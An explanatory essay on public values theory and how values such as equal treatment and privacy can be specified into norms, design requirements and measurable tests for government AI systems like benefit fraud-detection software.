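# Turning public values into norms that AI systems can be tested against

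## How public values differ from individual and market values

Public values are commitments that a political community largely shares about what its members may expect, what they owe, and how government should behave. Examples include equal treatment, privacy, free speech and open government. Scholars of public administration began studying these values seriously in the 1990s, to judge policies and public services by something other than cost and efficiency. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score risks and sort applications, and some scholars want to test those systems against these values too.

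If a city council asks whether the software that flags benefit applications for fraud checks is fair, an engineer cannot test that until someone has decided what fairness requires. It might require the software to apply one rule to every applicant, though a single rule can fall harder on one group than on another. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. Fairness might instead require that honest applicants from every group run the same risk of a wrongful flag, or that every flagged applicant receive a reason and a chance to reply. Each reading calls for a different test, and the engineer's own preference is a poor basis for choosing among them. A commitment shared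 by the whole community would be a better basis, provided such commitments exist and someone can say what they are.

### Bozeman's definition

The public management scholar Barry Bozeman gives a widely cited definition of public values in his 2007 book *Public Values and Public Interest*. He defines a society's public values as those that provide broad agreement, or "normative consensus", on the rights, benefits and privileges that citizens should or should not have; the obligations of citizens to society, the state and one another; and the principles on which governments and policies should rest.

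The benefits office has examples of all three parts of the definition. A person who meets the conditions for a housing benefit has a right to it whatever her ethnic origin, and nobody should have the privilege of getting it sooner because a cousin is an official. Applicants have an obligation to report their income truthfully. Obligations are easy to forget when discussing harm from algorithms, but they mean that catching fraud also serves a public value, which a test that counted only harm to applicants would leave out. The principles include that officials should act within the law and give reasons for their decisions, even when no applicant complains.

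Bozeman distinguishes public values from the public interest, which he defines as the outcomes that best serve a community's long-run survival and well-being. He treats the public interest as an ideal, whereas public values have specific content that a researcher can identify, which makes them better candidates for a test. Few other scholars define public values this explicitly. *As Good as It Gets?* (Rutgers, 2015) cites a review in which only 87 of 397 publications on public values defined the term.

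### Individual values, and why adding them up is not enough

An individual value is whatever a particular person holds to be important, whether or not others share it. It does not become a public value just because many people hold it. Everyone may value having a television and a nice couch, to use Rutgers's example, but these are still private wants. Suppose instead that people propose giving every family with children access to a computer, because children need one for their education and for taking part in society. This is a candidate for a public value, since its supporters defend it as good for the community and not only for themselves.

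The difference affects measurement. Suppose 95 of every 100 applicants are pleased with the new software because it speeds up their payments, while five who qualify lose theirs through a wrongful flag. The office would score excellently on a satisfaction survey but would still have broken its commitment to pay everyone who qualifies. In *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, Mark Moore (2018) of Harvard's Kennedy School makes a related complaint about treating citizens as customers. Government imposes duties as well as providing services, and he remarks that the most it can expect from people who must pay taxes or stop polluting is grudging compliance. Whether they feel satisfied is somewhat beside the point, as it is for an applicant under investigation for fraud.

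Adding up preferences also runs into a logical difficulty. Moore refers to theorems showing that people with different views cannot always reach a stable and consistent collective ranking. In the standard example, three people rank three values. Ana ranks speed above privacy and privacy above accuracy; Ben ranks privacy above accuracy and accuracy above speed; Carla ranks accuracy above speed and speed above privacy. Ana and Carla form a majority for speed over privacy, Ana and Ben for privacy over accuracy, and Ben and Carla for accuracy over speed. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, so the office cannot identify a top value. Moore replies that democracies nevertheless make collective choices every day, through elections, hearings and rule-making, and that the sensible aim is to improve those procedures.

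Some scholars still trace public values back to individuals. The management scholar Timo Meynhardt, for example, holds that public value "starts and ends within the individual." Rutgers doubts this because people learn their values from a culture, and the community decides what counts as private. The disagreement affects how researchers can identify public values. If public values reduce to individual ones, surveying people and resolving the conflicts could in principle be enough, but if they belong to a culture, finding them will also take argument and politics.

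### Market values and public value failure

A market value is what buyers are willing to pay for something, given what they can afford. *Creating Public Value* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge of value in private business as the "sovereign" customer who spends his or her own money. How much a customer counts therefore depends on income. Suppose the benefits office sold one-day appeals against a fraud flag to people who did not want to wait a month. An applicant with savings might offer €200, while another, already behind on rent, might manage €5. Measured by willingness to pay, the fast appeal is worth forty times as much to the first applicant, though the second may lose her home without it.

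In economics, a market fails when prices give false signals, for instance because a monopolist sets them, buyers lack information, or some of the costs fall on third parties. Bozeman and Sarewitz (2005), in *Public values and public failure in US science policy*, thought that policymakers relied too heavily on this account, and added the concept of public failure, or public value failure. This occurs when neither the market nor the public sector provides the goods and services that core public values require, even if the market is efficient.

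Bozeman and Sarewitz's leading case is drugs for AIDS. Private firms had too little incentive to pay for the early research, a textbook market failure, and public money filled the gap. Companies then developed effective drugs and earned considerable profits from them, which counts as success by the market standard. But when Bozeman and Sarewitz wrote in 2005, the vast majority of people with HIV worldwide had no access to the drugs because they could not afford them. They conclude that market efficiency and public value are separate dimensions, so success on one may go with success or failure on the other. Both can also fail together, as when the US government privatised the sale of images from its Landsat satellites in the 1980s. High prices kept scientists away from the data, and the programme nearly collapsed before Congress stepped in.

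The AIDS case is morally powerful, but it does not fit the theory neatly. Bozeman and Sarewitz define public values as what "a given society aspires to provide to all citizens," and most of the people without drugs lived outside the society that had paid for the research. Calling the outcome a public failure requires a commitment that extends across borders, and they do not show that such a consensus existed.

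Bozeman and Sarewitz also discuss the sale of human organs. Suppose a dying patient buys a kidney from a healthy person, and both prefer the exchange to no exchange. By market reasoning, nobody should stop them. Bozeman and Sarewitz reply that such sales degrade people and victimise the poor, and they take the US ban on organ trafficking as a clear signal that public values come before efficiency in this case. But *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019), a later survey of 2,666 American residents, found them polarised over paying donors, with no consensus against payment as such. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would bring, while about 18 percent would switch to supporting it if the gain were large enough. Respondents especially rejected direct payment by patients, which they thought unfair. Under that arrangement the patient's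 own money buys the organ, which is the feature of market value that public value theorists complain about.

Governments can cause a public value failure without any market by putting efficiency first. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, argue that efficiency is the main reason public agencies adopt automated decision systems, and they ran an experiment to see what citizens mind losing in exchange. They gave 1,460 American adults short descriptions of such systems at work in child welfare or criminal justice. Some descriptions, assigned at random, mentioned bias, a lack of transparency or a lack of human contact. The respondents then rated the government. Bias lowered their ratings by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual unit for how widely answers spread), and a lack of transparency lowered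 them by about a quarter. These effects held across political ideologies and among respondents whom the system would not personally affect. The last result matters most for distinguishing public from individual values, because people who mark a government down for treating strangers unfairly are not reporting a private want.

### Moore's "public value" in the singular

Bozeman's "public values" are easily confused with "public value" in the singular, a term from Moore's 1995 book *Creating Public Value*, which started a separate line of research on public management. Public value in Moore's sense is an improvement in people's lives or in society that managers create with public money and authority. Nabatchi's *Exploring the public values universe* likewise distinguishes public value, a managerial philosophy that aims at outcomes, from public values, which supply a normative consensus.

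Moore's central tool is the "strategic triangle." A manager with a plan has to show that the result is worth having, that the organisation can produce it, and that the people who authorise and pay for it will give it legitimacy and support. Moore and colleagues also insist on separating outputs from outcomes. The number of applications the software flags in a week is an output, while an outcome would be less money lost to fraud with eligible families still getting paid. The public as a whole judges that outcome, since tax revenue and legal authority belong to everyone.

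Suppose the fraud software recovers €10 million and wrongly stops payments to 300 families. Under Bozeman's definition, the families' right to their benefit is a standard that the office has breached, and the recovered money does not cancel the breach. Moore would not simply count the result as a net gain either. Moore and colleagues count justice as well as welfare, for individuals and for the community, and they include equal protection of rights in public value. But Moore leaves managers and the people who authorise them to weigh these things case by case, because he doubts that there is a useful general answer. Bozeman and Johnson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, call the two theories "quite different." The political scientist Patrick Roberts, in a review of Bozeman's 2007 book, saw less difference between them, since Moore's managers serve ends much like those that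 Bozeman describes. The plural sense is more useful for testing an AI system, because a tester can check a particular system against a standard, whereas the value that a programme creates may take years to appear and depends on much besides the software.

### What Americans agree on

Bozeman's definition of public values depends on consensus. *Public values* (Bozeman, 2019) used a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens to separate consensus values from contested ones. *What Do We Want From AI?*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Bozeman's co-author John Nelson, reports that over 90 percent of respondents supported free speech and religious freedom, equality between men and women, equal access to civil rights, physical liberty, and protection from physical harm. Over 80 percent supported the protection of minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity, and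 privacy.

These numbers are high for a country as divided as the United States, and they count against the view that talk of shared values is empty. They are weaker evidence of what people would accept in practice. The same survey also gave respondents short decision scenarios, and Bozeman reports that their answers were inconsistent. *Is health care a public value*, which also draws on a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, found inconsistent beliefs about access to health care and introduced the term "public values dissonance" to describe them.

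Jacoby (2014), in *Is There a Culture War?*, concluded that survey results contradict any notion of a consensus on fundamental principles. Americans in a 2006 election study ranked seven values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order, morality, individualism and patriotism. Their rankings differed enormously, and along political lines. The two surveys are compatible, however, because they set different tasks. A respondent can endorse both freedom and equality when asked about them separately and still disagree with her neighbour about which should take priority when they conflict. AI systems tend to require such choices. A fraud check that uses more personal data may catch more false claims, but it will intrude further on privacy, so two citizens who both belong to the 80 percent for privacy may disagree about whether it should use the extra data.

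People may also agree on the name of a value but not on what it means. Nelson writes in Issues in Science and Technology that nobody opposes fairness as a general idea, but that applying it to real cases causes fierce arguments, such as the long dispute over affirmative action in hiring and college admissions. One side thinks fairness means ignoring an applicant's race and the other thinks it means making up for past exclusion, yet both could give the same answer in a survey. The benefits office has the same problem with its three readings of fairness. A finding that over 90 percent of citizens want equal access to civil rights does not help the office choose among them, but it does mean that the office cannot regard equal treatment as optional or as the concern of only one department.

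### Found in surveys or justified by argument

Scholars disagree about what makes a value public. *Public Values Theory* (Bozeman and Fukumoto, 2019) lists this "identification problem" as one of three problems that hold the field back.

One camp treats what the public values as a matter of fact. Bozeman and Sarewitz hold that researchers can identify a particular culture's values by empirical inquiry, and they cite the United States' founding documents as a source that already states a core set. Schiff and colleagues go further and call public opinion arguably the most important arbiter of whether a public value failure has occurred. AlgoSoc's *The Future of Public Values in the Algorithmic Society* (2025) reports a similar view from the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein, who said at a 2025 conference in Amsterdam that researchers do not know people's values if they do not talk to them.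 This view is attractive because it keeps officials and engineers from passing off their own convictions as the public's.

The weakness of basing public values on public opinion is that opinion can be unjust and can change. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has begun a repeated survey of what citizens think about AI. In the first round, with about a thousand participants, people who used AI considered public values less important than non-users did. Natali Helberger, who co-directs the programme, took this to mean that people care less about values the more they use AI. One round of a survey cannot establish that, since people who care less may take up AI sooner. If she is right, though, an office that set its privacy standard by current opinion would relax it year by year as AI use grew, although nobody had given a reason why privacy should matter less.

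The other camp defines public values by the reasons given for them. Rutgers would remove consensus from the definition and call a value public when people propose it and defend it as being in the general interest. Wide support adds weight to the claim but does not make it true. This lets a minority assert a right before the majority accepts it, which a definition based only on consensus does not. But "the general interest" is no easier to define than "public value," and Rutgers admits that each ends up defining the other. His account also does not settle who judges the arguments. José van Dijck, a professor of media and digital society at Utrecht, told the AlgoSoc conference that people negotiate public values within the institutions where they are active. Nelson also trusts deliberation, in which citizens learn about a technology and work out their priorities together. Bozeman belongs partly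 to both camps. He defines public values by consensus and uses surveys to find them, yet Roberts describes him as a redoubtable advocate of a social science that proposes ideals for politics.

This disagreement is less of a problem than it looks for someone who has to test a system, because they have two separate questions to answer. The first is whether a community holds a value, which is largely a factual question, with surveys, constitutions and statutes all serving as evidence. The second is what the value requires of a particular piece of software, which calls for reasoned argument and a decision by someone with the authority to make it. The first question is easy to answer for equal treatment, because law, public opinion and argument all agree. It is harder for newer candidates such as human contact in public services. Schiff and colleagues point out that citizens may miss a caseworker's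 empathy but also be glad to avoid prejudice.

### From a value to a pass mark

Turning a shared value into a test takes several steps, each of which adds something new. The table shows these steps for privacy at the benefits office.

| Step | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A commitment that the community shares | Privacy |
| Norm | What must, may or must not happen in this context | The fraud check may use only information that the office needs to decide the claim |
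| Design requirement | A property that the system or the procedure around it must have | The software cannot read the field that records an applicant's nationality |
| Measure | The quantity or graded judgement that a test produces | The number of checks in a month's log in which the software read that field |
| Pass mark | The result that counts as meeting the norm | Zero |

Designers often draw the upper part of this chain as a diagram called a values hierarchy. People who agree on the top row can still disagree about any row below it. For example, a critic might accept the norm but object that a postcode can serve as a proxy for nationality, so the software could pass the test and still violate the norm.

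In the Dutch child benefit scandal, algorithms wrongly classified parents as fraudulent after personal information was used illegitimately. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen (2024), in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, cite the scandal as a reason to connect research on public values with the building of AI systems. In their view, the two have hardly been connected so far. They propose treating public values as normative values against which developers and public servants can test a system. They doubt that anyone can draw up a single fixed list, because values overlap and change their meaning with the context. They would instead define each value in concrete, measurable terms and decide for each context which values a system must respect. For privacy, they would link a norm from European data protection law to a requirement in an ISO standard,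 one of the technical standards that industry already uses.

Slingerland and colleagues want to build a toolbox containing a method for mapping the relevant values during design, a library of code and design patterns, and an instrument for testing the finished system. Public servants would use the instrument periodically, because some AI systems change their behaviour over time and may come to violate values they complied with at launch. To test the toolbox, the researchers plan to compare developers who use it with a control group who do not, and to have experts judge the resulting systems. They use only the third part of Bozeman's definition, the principles on which governments and policies should rest, so an applicant's rights and duties are included only where a principle of government covers them. Their 2024 publication is a doctoral research plan without results. They had finished a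 literature review and were preparing a survey of experts to decide which values belong in the framework.

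## Finding which public values apply to a system

An office that wants to test its software against public values first has to work out which values the software touches. Equal treatment is an obvious one for a program that flags housing benefit claims, while the public value of environmental health has little to do with it. Huijbregts, George and Bekkers (2021), in *Public values assessment as a practice*, define this work as identifying, reflecting on and deciding on public values for a given policy issue. They reviewed 114 empirical studies of it and argue that there is no universal way to do it. Nearly half of the studies came from environmental research and only 9 percent from public administration, so officials will find more precedents for environmental policy than for handling benefit claims.

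The literature on designing technology around values suggests a sensible order of work. The office describes how it will use the system, lists the people it affects, and collects candidate values from several sources. It then merges overlapping values, ranks those that remain, and records its reasons.

### The use and the people it affects

The description has to be specific, because the same software can affect different values in different procedures. If a fraud flag only prompts a caseworker to phone the applicant, the main concerns may be privacy and courtesy. If the flag stops a payment automatically, the applicant's right to the benefit is at stake, and so is her chance to reply before the money stops.

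The philosopher Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who don't interact with it but may be affected by it. At the benefits office, the direct stakeholders include the caseworkers who read the risk scores and the applicants who enter their details online. Indirect stakeholders include taxpayers and a landlord waiting for an applicant's rent. An applicant's partner and children can also be indirect stakeholders. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Smart Check, a pilot program in Amsterdam that scored welfare applications for possible fraud, used data on family composition. Such data describe family members who may never have applied for welfare themselves.

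The hardest people to find are those who need a benefit but do not claim it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, warn that a badly balanced system may deter people from applying because they fear being falsely accused of fraud. These people do not appear in a benefits office's records, so the office would have to reach them another way, such as through debt counsellors or food banks.

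### Where candidate values come from

Constitutions and statutes are the natural place to start because the office already has to obey them. Moore (2014), in *Public Value Accounting*, also writes that some values held by individuals become "collectively endorsed" through democratic processes, and a statute is about the clearest evidence of that endorsement. But legislators write laws for the problems they can foresee. When a person handled every claim, nobody needed a law that guaranteed contact with a person, so a search of old statutes could miss the value of human contact.

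Published inventories of public values help an office notice values it has forgotten. *Public Values: An Inventory* (Beck Jørgensen and Bozeman, 2007) collects values from public administration journals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Scandinavia, published between 1990 and 2003, and groups related values into "constellations." It therefore reflects what scholars in a few rich democracies were writing about before AI was common in government. KPU's *Framework 1*, an open textbook chapter that presents the inventory to students, warns that the inventory is not universal.

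Other lists are shorter or more specific to one use. In Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson gives nine values that he and Bozeman use to assess new technologies, including equal rights, the rule of law, public safety and environmental health. Privacy and transparency are not listed separately, though "civil liberties" and "democratic governance" could cover them. Kennisnet's *WaardenWijzer voor digitalisering in onderwijs en onderzoek*, a Dutch guide for schools and universities, starts from humanity, justice and autonomy. A guide written for education will fit a classroom better than a general inventory does, but it helps little with a claimant's duty to report her income.

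Surveys reach far more people than meetings do, and they can show whether support for a value is broad, as Bozeman's survey did. However, respondents usually rate only what the researchers thought to ask about. Nelson adds that views of a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind those views are steadier. Answers about how much privacy matters should therefore stay accurate longer than answers about whether the office should buy a certain program.

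Interviews can bring up values that nobody put on a questionnaire. A claimant might say that the worst part of a fraud check was her neighbours finding out. But interviewers talk to few people, and anyone who distrusts the office may well refuse. Deliberation gives people time to form a considered position, and Nelson expects such positions to be more stable than quick answers to a poll. But deliberation also takes up evenings and weekends, when a single parent with two jobs may not be free.

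### The expert survey and paired ranking

Expert panels know about failures that most citizens have never encountered, and they can do the tedious work of merging and ranking a long list of values. They often use a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the rounds let people change their minds.

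Slingerland and colleagues designed a Delphi survey to choose the values for their planned toolbox. They would recruit experts in ethics, digital ethics, AI and e-government, and give them a list of values from the literature. The experts would first remove overlaps, such as that between transparency and openness. A value would stay on the list if a majority voted to include it in at least two consecutive rounds. Suppose 20 experts vote on openness, and the votes in favour over four rounds are 12, 9, 11 and 13. Openness meets the rule only after the fourth round, because it had no majority in the second.

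The experts then rank the surviving values by comparing them two at a time and choosing the more important of each pair. The ranking is final once it has stayed the same for two consecutive rounds. A set of *n* values contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten values require 45 comparisons and twenty require 190. Removing overlapping values first therefore saves many comparisons. Comparing pairs also makes experts choose between values, such as privacy and transparency, that they could both rate "very important" on a scale.

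A ranking can be stable, however, even when the experts disagree. If 11 of the 20 experts prefer privacy to transparency in every round, the order of those two values will stay the same, although the other nine think it is wrong. Majority preferences can also be circular, as they were for Ana, Ben and Carla, so that each of the three values wins one comparison and loses one. Slingerland and colleagues accept that the importance of a value depends on its context, yet their experts would compare values in general. An office could use the resulting list as a starting point but would have to reconsider the order for its own system. The plan also includes interviews with developers and public servants but none with citizens. The survey was still in preparation in 2024, and no results appear to have come out since.

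Delphi surveys can also map disagreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round "Policy Delphi" on the future of AI governance in Europe to examine the tensions that experts see there. For a benefits office, a lasting split among experts would show where a ranking needs the most careful defence.

### Ranking values by how people react to failures

Citizens can also rank values, or researchers can infer their priorities from an experiment. Schiff and colleagues ran such an experiment on fairness, transparency and human responsiveness. They chose these three because research, news coverage and AI ethics documents suggested that government use of AI put them most at risk. They preregistered the study, fixing their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose one afterwards to suit the results.

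Each respondent read one of eight short descriptions of a local agency using a predictive algorithm. In four of them, a child welfare department used it to estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect, and in the other four, a court used it to estimate whether a detainee would fail to appear for trial. For each agency, one version mentioned bias, one a lack of transparency, one a lack of human responsiveness, and one no failure. The descriptions were assigned at random, so differences in the average ratings can be attributed to them. Respondents rated their feelings about the government's use of the algorithm, their trust in its decisions, and its effect on the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10. The table shows how much each failure changed the average rating, compared with the version that mentioned none.

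| Failure described | Feelings | Trust | Service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

Bias lowered the quality rating by 0.31 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues put the effect of poor transparency at a quarter of a standard deviation in their introduction, which is a little high, since their detailed results range from 0.16 for trust to 0.21 for feelings. For human responsiveness, only the drop in feelings was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

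Fairness came first on all three ratings, but its lead over transparency is about half a point, and each estimate has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of nearly 0.4. The case for ranking fairness above transparency is therefore weaker than the case for ranking it above human contact. The order also depends on how bad each description sounded. If people compared a story of gross bias with one about a slightly unhelpful phone line, fairness would come first almost regardless of what they valued. Schiff and colleagues took their wording from real news coverage to keep it realistic, and they acknowledge that the results depend on it. They recruited respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

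### When the public misjudges the people affected

Schiff and colleagues found that people object to unfair treatment of strangers, but people who care about strangers may still be wrong about what those strangers want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan measured this mistake in three surveys about welfare benefits.

The first study had 987 American participants, about 20 percent of whom were claiming welfare. They considered 36 versions of an AI program that would decide claims one to six weeks sooner than a public servant, who would take eight weeks, but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more claims. For each version, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Some participants answered for themselves. Of the others, those claiming welfare tried to answer as someone not claiming it would, and vice versa. Those who answered for themselves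 would accept, on average, 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved.

That average mostly reflects the views of non-claimants. Claimants scored the AI program 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. Because claimants made up about a fifth of the sample, the overall average is roughly 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. Asking non-claimants to imagine a claimant's position did not solve the problem, because their estimates of claimants' willingness to let AI decide were 6.4 points too high.

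Dong and colleagues then surveyed 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. This time they paid participants a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claimants in the American survey had been off by 4.8 points, so the two groups differed less there. Non-claimants' accuracy showed no detectable difference based on whether they had claimed other benefits or knew a claimant. An office should therefore be wary of letting a sympathetic official speak for claimants, even one who used to be a claimant.

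The Max Planck Society describes the result as non-recipients overestimating how much recipients trust AI. But the scores measure a preference for AI over a public servant, and a claimant might trust a program and still prefer to deal with a person. The UK survey asked separately about trust in a government that introduced such a program, and people who disliked the program also tended to report losing trust in that government.

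Gaps of four to six points out of 100 are small, and people within each group differed far more than that, so a survey of the general public is still useful. But it errs consistently in one direction, so an office that relied on it would give claimants somewhat more automation than they want.

The third survey suggests that the office might also be asking about the wrong things. Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans, half of them claimants, choose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups weighed accuracy similarly. Non-claimants overestimated how much speed and accuracy mattered to claimants. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise. A survey that offers only speed and accuracy cannot identify those things, so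 the office would need to interview claimants before it settles its list.

### What people value and what they ought to value

Even a perfect survey of everyone affected could identify the wrong values, because people sometimes value things they should not. Van de Poel gives the example of people who find it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age. Discrimination is not morally valuable just because they find it important, so designers who build in whatever stakeholders ask for may build in prejudice.

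Van de Poel replies that designers should look for the values that people have good reason to pursue, rather than accept stated values uncritically. He leaves this decision to stakeholders rather than to the designers or their clients. Stakeholders should examine the values together in a moral deliberation and stay open to values that none of them mentioned at first.

Suppose residents at a public meeting ask the benefits office to check claims from one immigrant neighbourhood more strictly. When the chair asks why, they answer that fraud is more common there. The office can investigate that claim, and the residents' underlying concern, protecting public money, is a legitimate public value. But that value does not justify treating honest people as suspects because of their address or origin, so the office can keep the value and reject the demand. In the same way, it should ask claimants why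 they are reluctant about AI. Disliking computers is a private preference, but anyone in the same position could share the fear of losing their rent money with nobody to explain the mistake to.

Deliberation does not guarantee a just answer. Van de Poel warns that when stakeholders negotiate, the result may suit the powerful and neglect marginalised people or future generations. Critics have also said that design for values lacks a moral foundation and that it assumes universal values too readily. Van de Poel thinks that an approach meant for people who disagree about morality should not commit itself to a single moral theory. This is reasonable, but it leaves participants without an agreed theory for judging when their deliberation has gone wrong. They can at least record their reasons so that outsiders can challenge them. Part of the benefits office's record might look like this.

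| Candidate | Source | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Law and surveys | Keep, high priority | A wrongful flag can cost a family its income |
| Openness | Published inventory | Merge with transparency | Both came down to telling applicants how the office decides |
| Human contact | Interviews with claimants | Keep, lower priority | Claimants need a way to explain errors, though some fear prejudiced caseworkers |
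| Stricter checks for one neighbourhood | Public meeting | Reject | Protecting public money does not justify suspicion based on address |

The record should also name the people who did the work. Huijbregts and colleagues distinguish between those who initiate an assessment, those who carry it out and those who take part as respondents. If the department that bought the software filled all three roles, a reader would have good reason to doubt the ranking, even if each entry looked sensible.

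## Turning a value into norms for a particular context

The benefits office has recorded equal treatment, transparency and human contact as values to keep, but an engineer still could not test software against any of them. Van de Poel divides the remaining work into two steps. Conceptualisation is defining a value in general terms, for instance whether privacy is about secrecy or control. Specification is working out what the value requires in one context, by translating it into norms and then into design requirements. A philosopher can do much of the conceptualisation without knowing anything about benefit claims, but specification requires people who know the setting, including what happens to an applicant when the software makes a mistake.

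### Three conceptions of privacy

Designers can easily skip conceptualisation because the meaning of a value seems obvious. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) quotes an example by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Engineers protecting privacy in a hospital's patient records might restrict each data field to authorised staff. A critic could object that privacy means control over information about oneself, in which case only the patient should have access by default.

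Van de Poel applies three conceptions of privacy to a similar case, an e-health app. If privacy is secrecy, information about a person is private as long as others do not know it. The app should then collect only the personal data it needs to function, store the data anonymously if possible, and delete them after some time.

If privacy means control, people should decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. European data protection law often expresses this as informed consent. The app therefore needs a screen where users can make these choices and change them later, and a database that records them.

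The third conception, contextual integrity, comes from Nissenbaum. People find it appropriate to share certain information in one setting but not in another. Most think it appropriate for their doctor to see their medical data, for example, but not for their employer to see it. On this view, the designers have to establish the norms for sharing first, and then build the app to regulate the flow of data accordingly.

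Suppose a user taps "agree" and an app sends her blood pressure readings to her employer. The app has respected her privacy if privacy means control over her information, but she has lost some privacy if it means secrecy. Under contextual integrity, the app should probably have blocked the transfer, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. A tester would need to know which conception of privacy the designers had chosen to say whether the app had passed.

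### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel specifies values using a values hierarchy, with values at the top and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his examples, a housing system for hens, the value is animal welfare and one norm is that each hen should have enough living space. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports the matching requirement as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, which is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* gives the figure as 1,100 square centimetres.

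Both figures specify "enough living space," but neither follows logically from it. To choose one, a designer has to add evidence about how hens behave and a judgement about how much discomfort is acceptable. The norm does not follow logically from the value either, because someone who cares about hens could start from a different norm.

The Delft institute's blog post argues that the usual diagram omits a level between the value and the norms, the designer's conception of the value. Adding it also helps to show where people disagree. Two people who argue about floor space may disagree about whether welfare consists in living naturally or in not feeling stress, which measuring cages will not settle.

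Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards, by asking what each requirement is for. With software that an office already owns, this can reveal values that nobody wrote down. If the fraud software reads applicants' postcodes and nobody can say why, the office has a good reason to remove the field. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, take four possible answers from Van de Poel's earlier work. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it.

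Aizenberg and van den Hoven use the hierarchy in a roadmap for designing AI around human rights. At the top they put the four values behind the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, with dignity as the root of the others. Stakeholders then work out the lower levels through interviews, imagined scenarios and prototypes. For example, they interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erase one's data. They then turn consent into a requirement that users opt in, and confidentiality into the use of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them.

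Starting from the Charter avoids much of the argument about the top level, since EU member states have already adopted it, but it doesn't settle the lower levels. Aizenberg and van den Hoven warn that these three norms may be insufficient or irrelevant in another context, and they leave implementing the roadmap to later work.

### When a specification is adequate

Because the steps are not deductions, designers need another way to judge a specification. Van de Poel asks whether meeting the design requirements would count as respecting the value. He says each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the response should also be sufficient. Painting the henhouse green would not be an appropriate response to animal welfare. Giving hens enough space is appropriate but not sufficient, because they also need nests to lay in, which his hierarchy covers with a separate norm. The design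 requirements must be more specific than the norms about where they apply, what to aim for and what to do.

Even an adequate hierarchy does not show that anyone should build the system. When van de Poel presented the hen example in a lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design battery cages. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, he agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. Similarly, an office can draw up a careful hierarchy for fraud software without showing that it needs the software.

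The two conditions are also hard to apply with confidence in advance. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, explain part of the reason. They model norms as conditions that conduct either meets or violates, and values as objectives that conduct promotes to varying degrees. A system can meet every norm and still do little for the value, because the norms may be incomplete, out of date or mistaken. The norms may also rule out conduct that would serve the value well. Sileno and Zurek conclude that regulators have to keep assessing the norms themselves, separately from checking compliance.

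### Writing down the context

"Context" is a broad term, so a designer needs to break it into a short list of parts. Five parts cover most of what matters: the task, the institution, the people affected, the applicable law and the consequences of an error.

An activity often has value beyond its goal. Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend separating the goal from the value of the practice around it. When a university counsellor helps a student choose courses, the goal is a suitable curriculum, which an algorithm could produce. But the conversation also builds trust, and the counsellor can support a student who is anxious. A designer who wrote down only the goal would overlook that trust and support.

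Suppose a city's benefits office wants an app that tells citizens which benefits they may claim. The designers could describe its context as follows.

- **Task:** The app asks about income, rent and household, and then lists benefits that the user may be entitled to. It does not decide claims.
- **Institution:** The office runs the app and also investigates fraud, so some users will hesitate to tell it anything.
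- **People affected:** These include users, their partners and children, and caseworkers who receive the resulting claims.
- **Law:** Statutes set the conditions for each benefit, and data protection law limits what the office may collect.
- **Cost of error:** A wrong "yes" costs the user an hour filling in a form. A wrong "no" may cost her several hundred euros a month, and she may never find out.

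### A hierarchy for the benefits app

In this example, the value is equal treatment, which the designers take to mean that people with the same entitlement should have the same chance of learning about it and receiving it. The first two columns of the table show four norms and the requirements that specify them. The third shows what happens if the office later changes the app's task to deciding claims.

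| Norm for an app that gives advice | Design requirement | If the app decides claims |
|---|---|---|
| The same facts must lead to the same answer | The app applies only the legal conditions for each benefit | Norm and requirement stay the same |
| People who read poorly must be able to follow the advice | Short sentences, and a phone line that gives the same answers | The norm stays, but decision letters must now be readable too |
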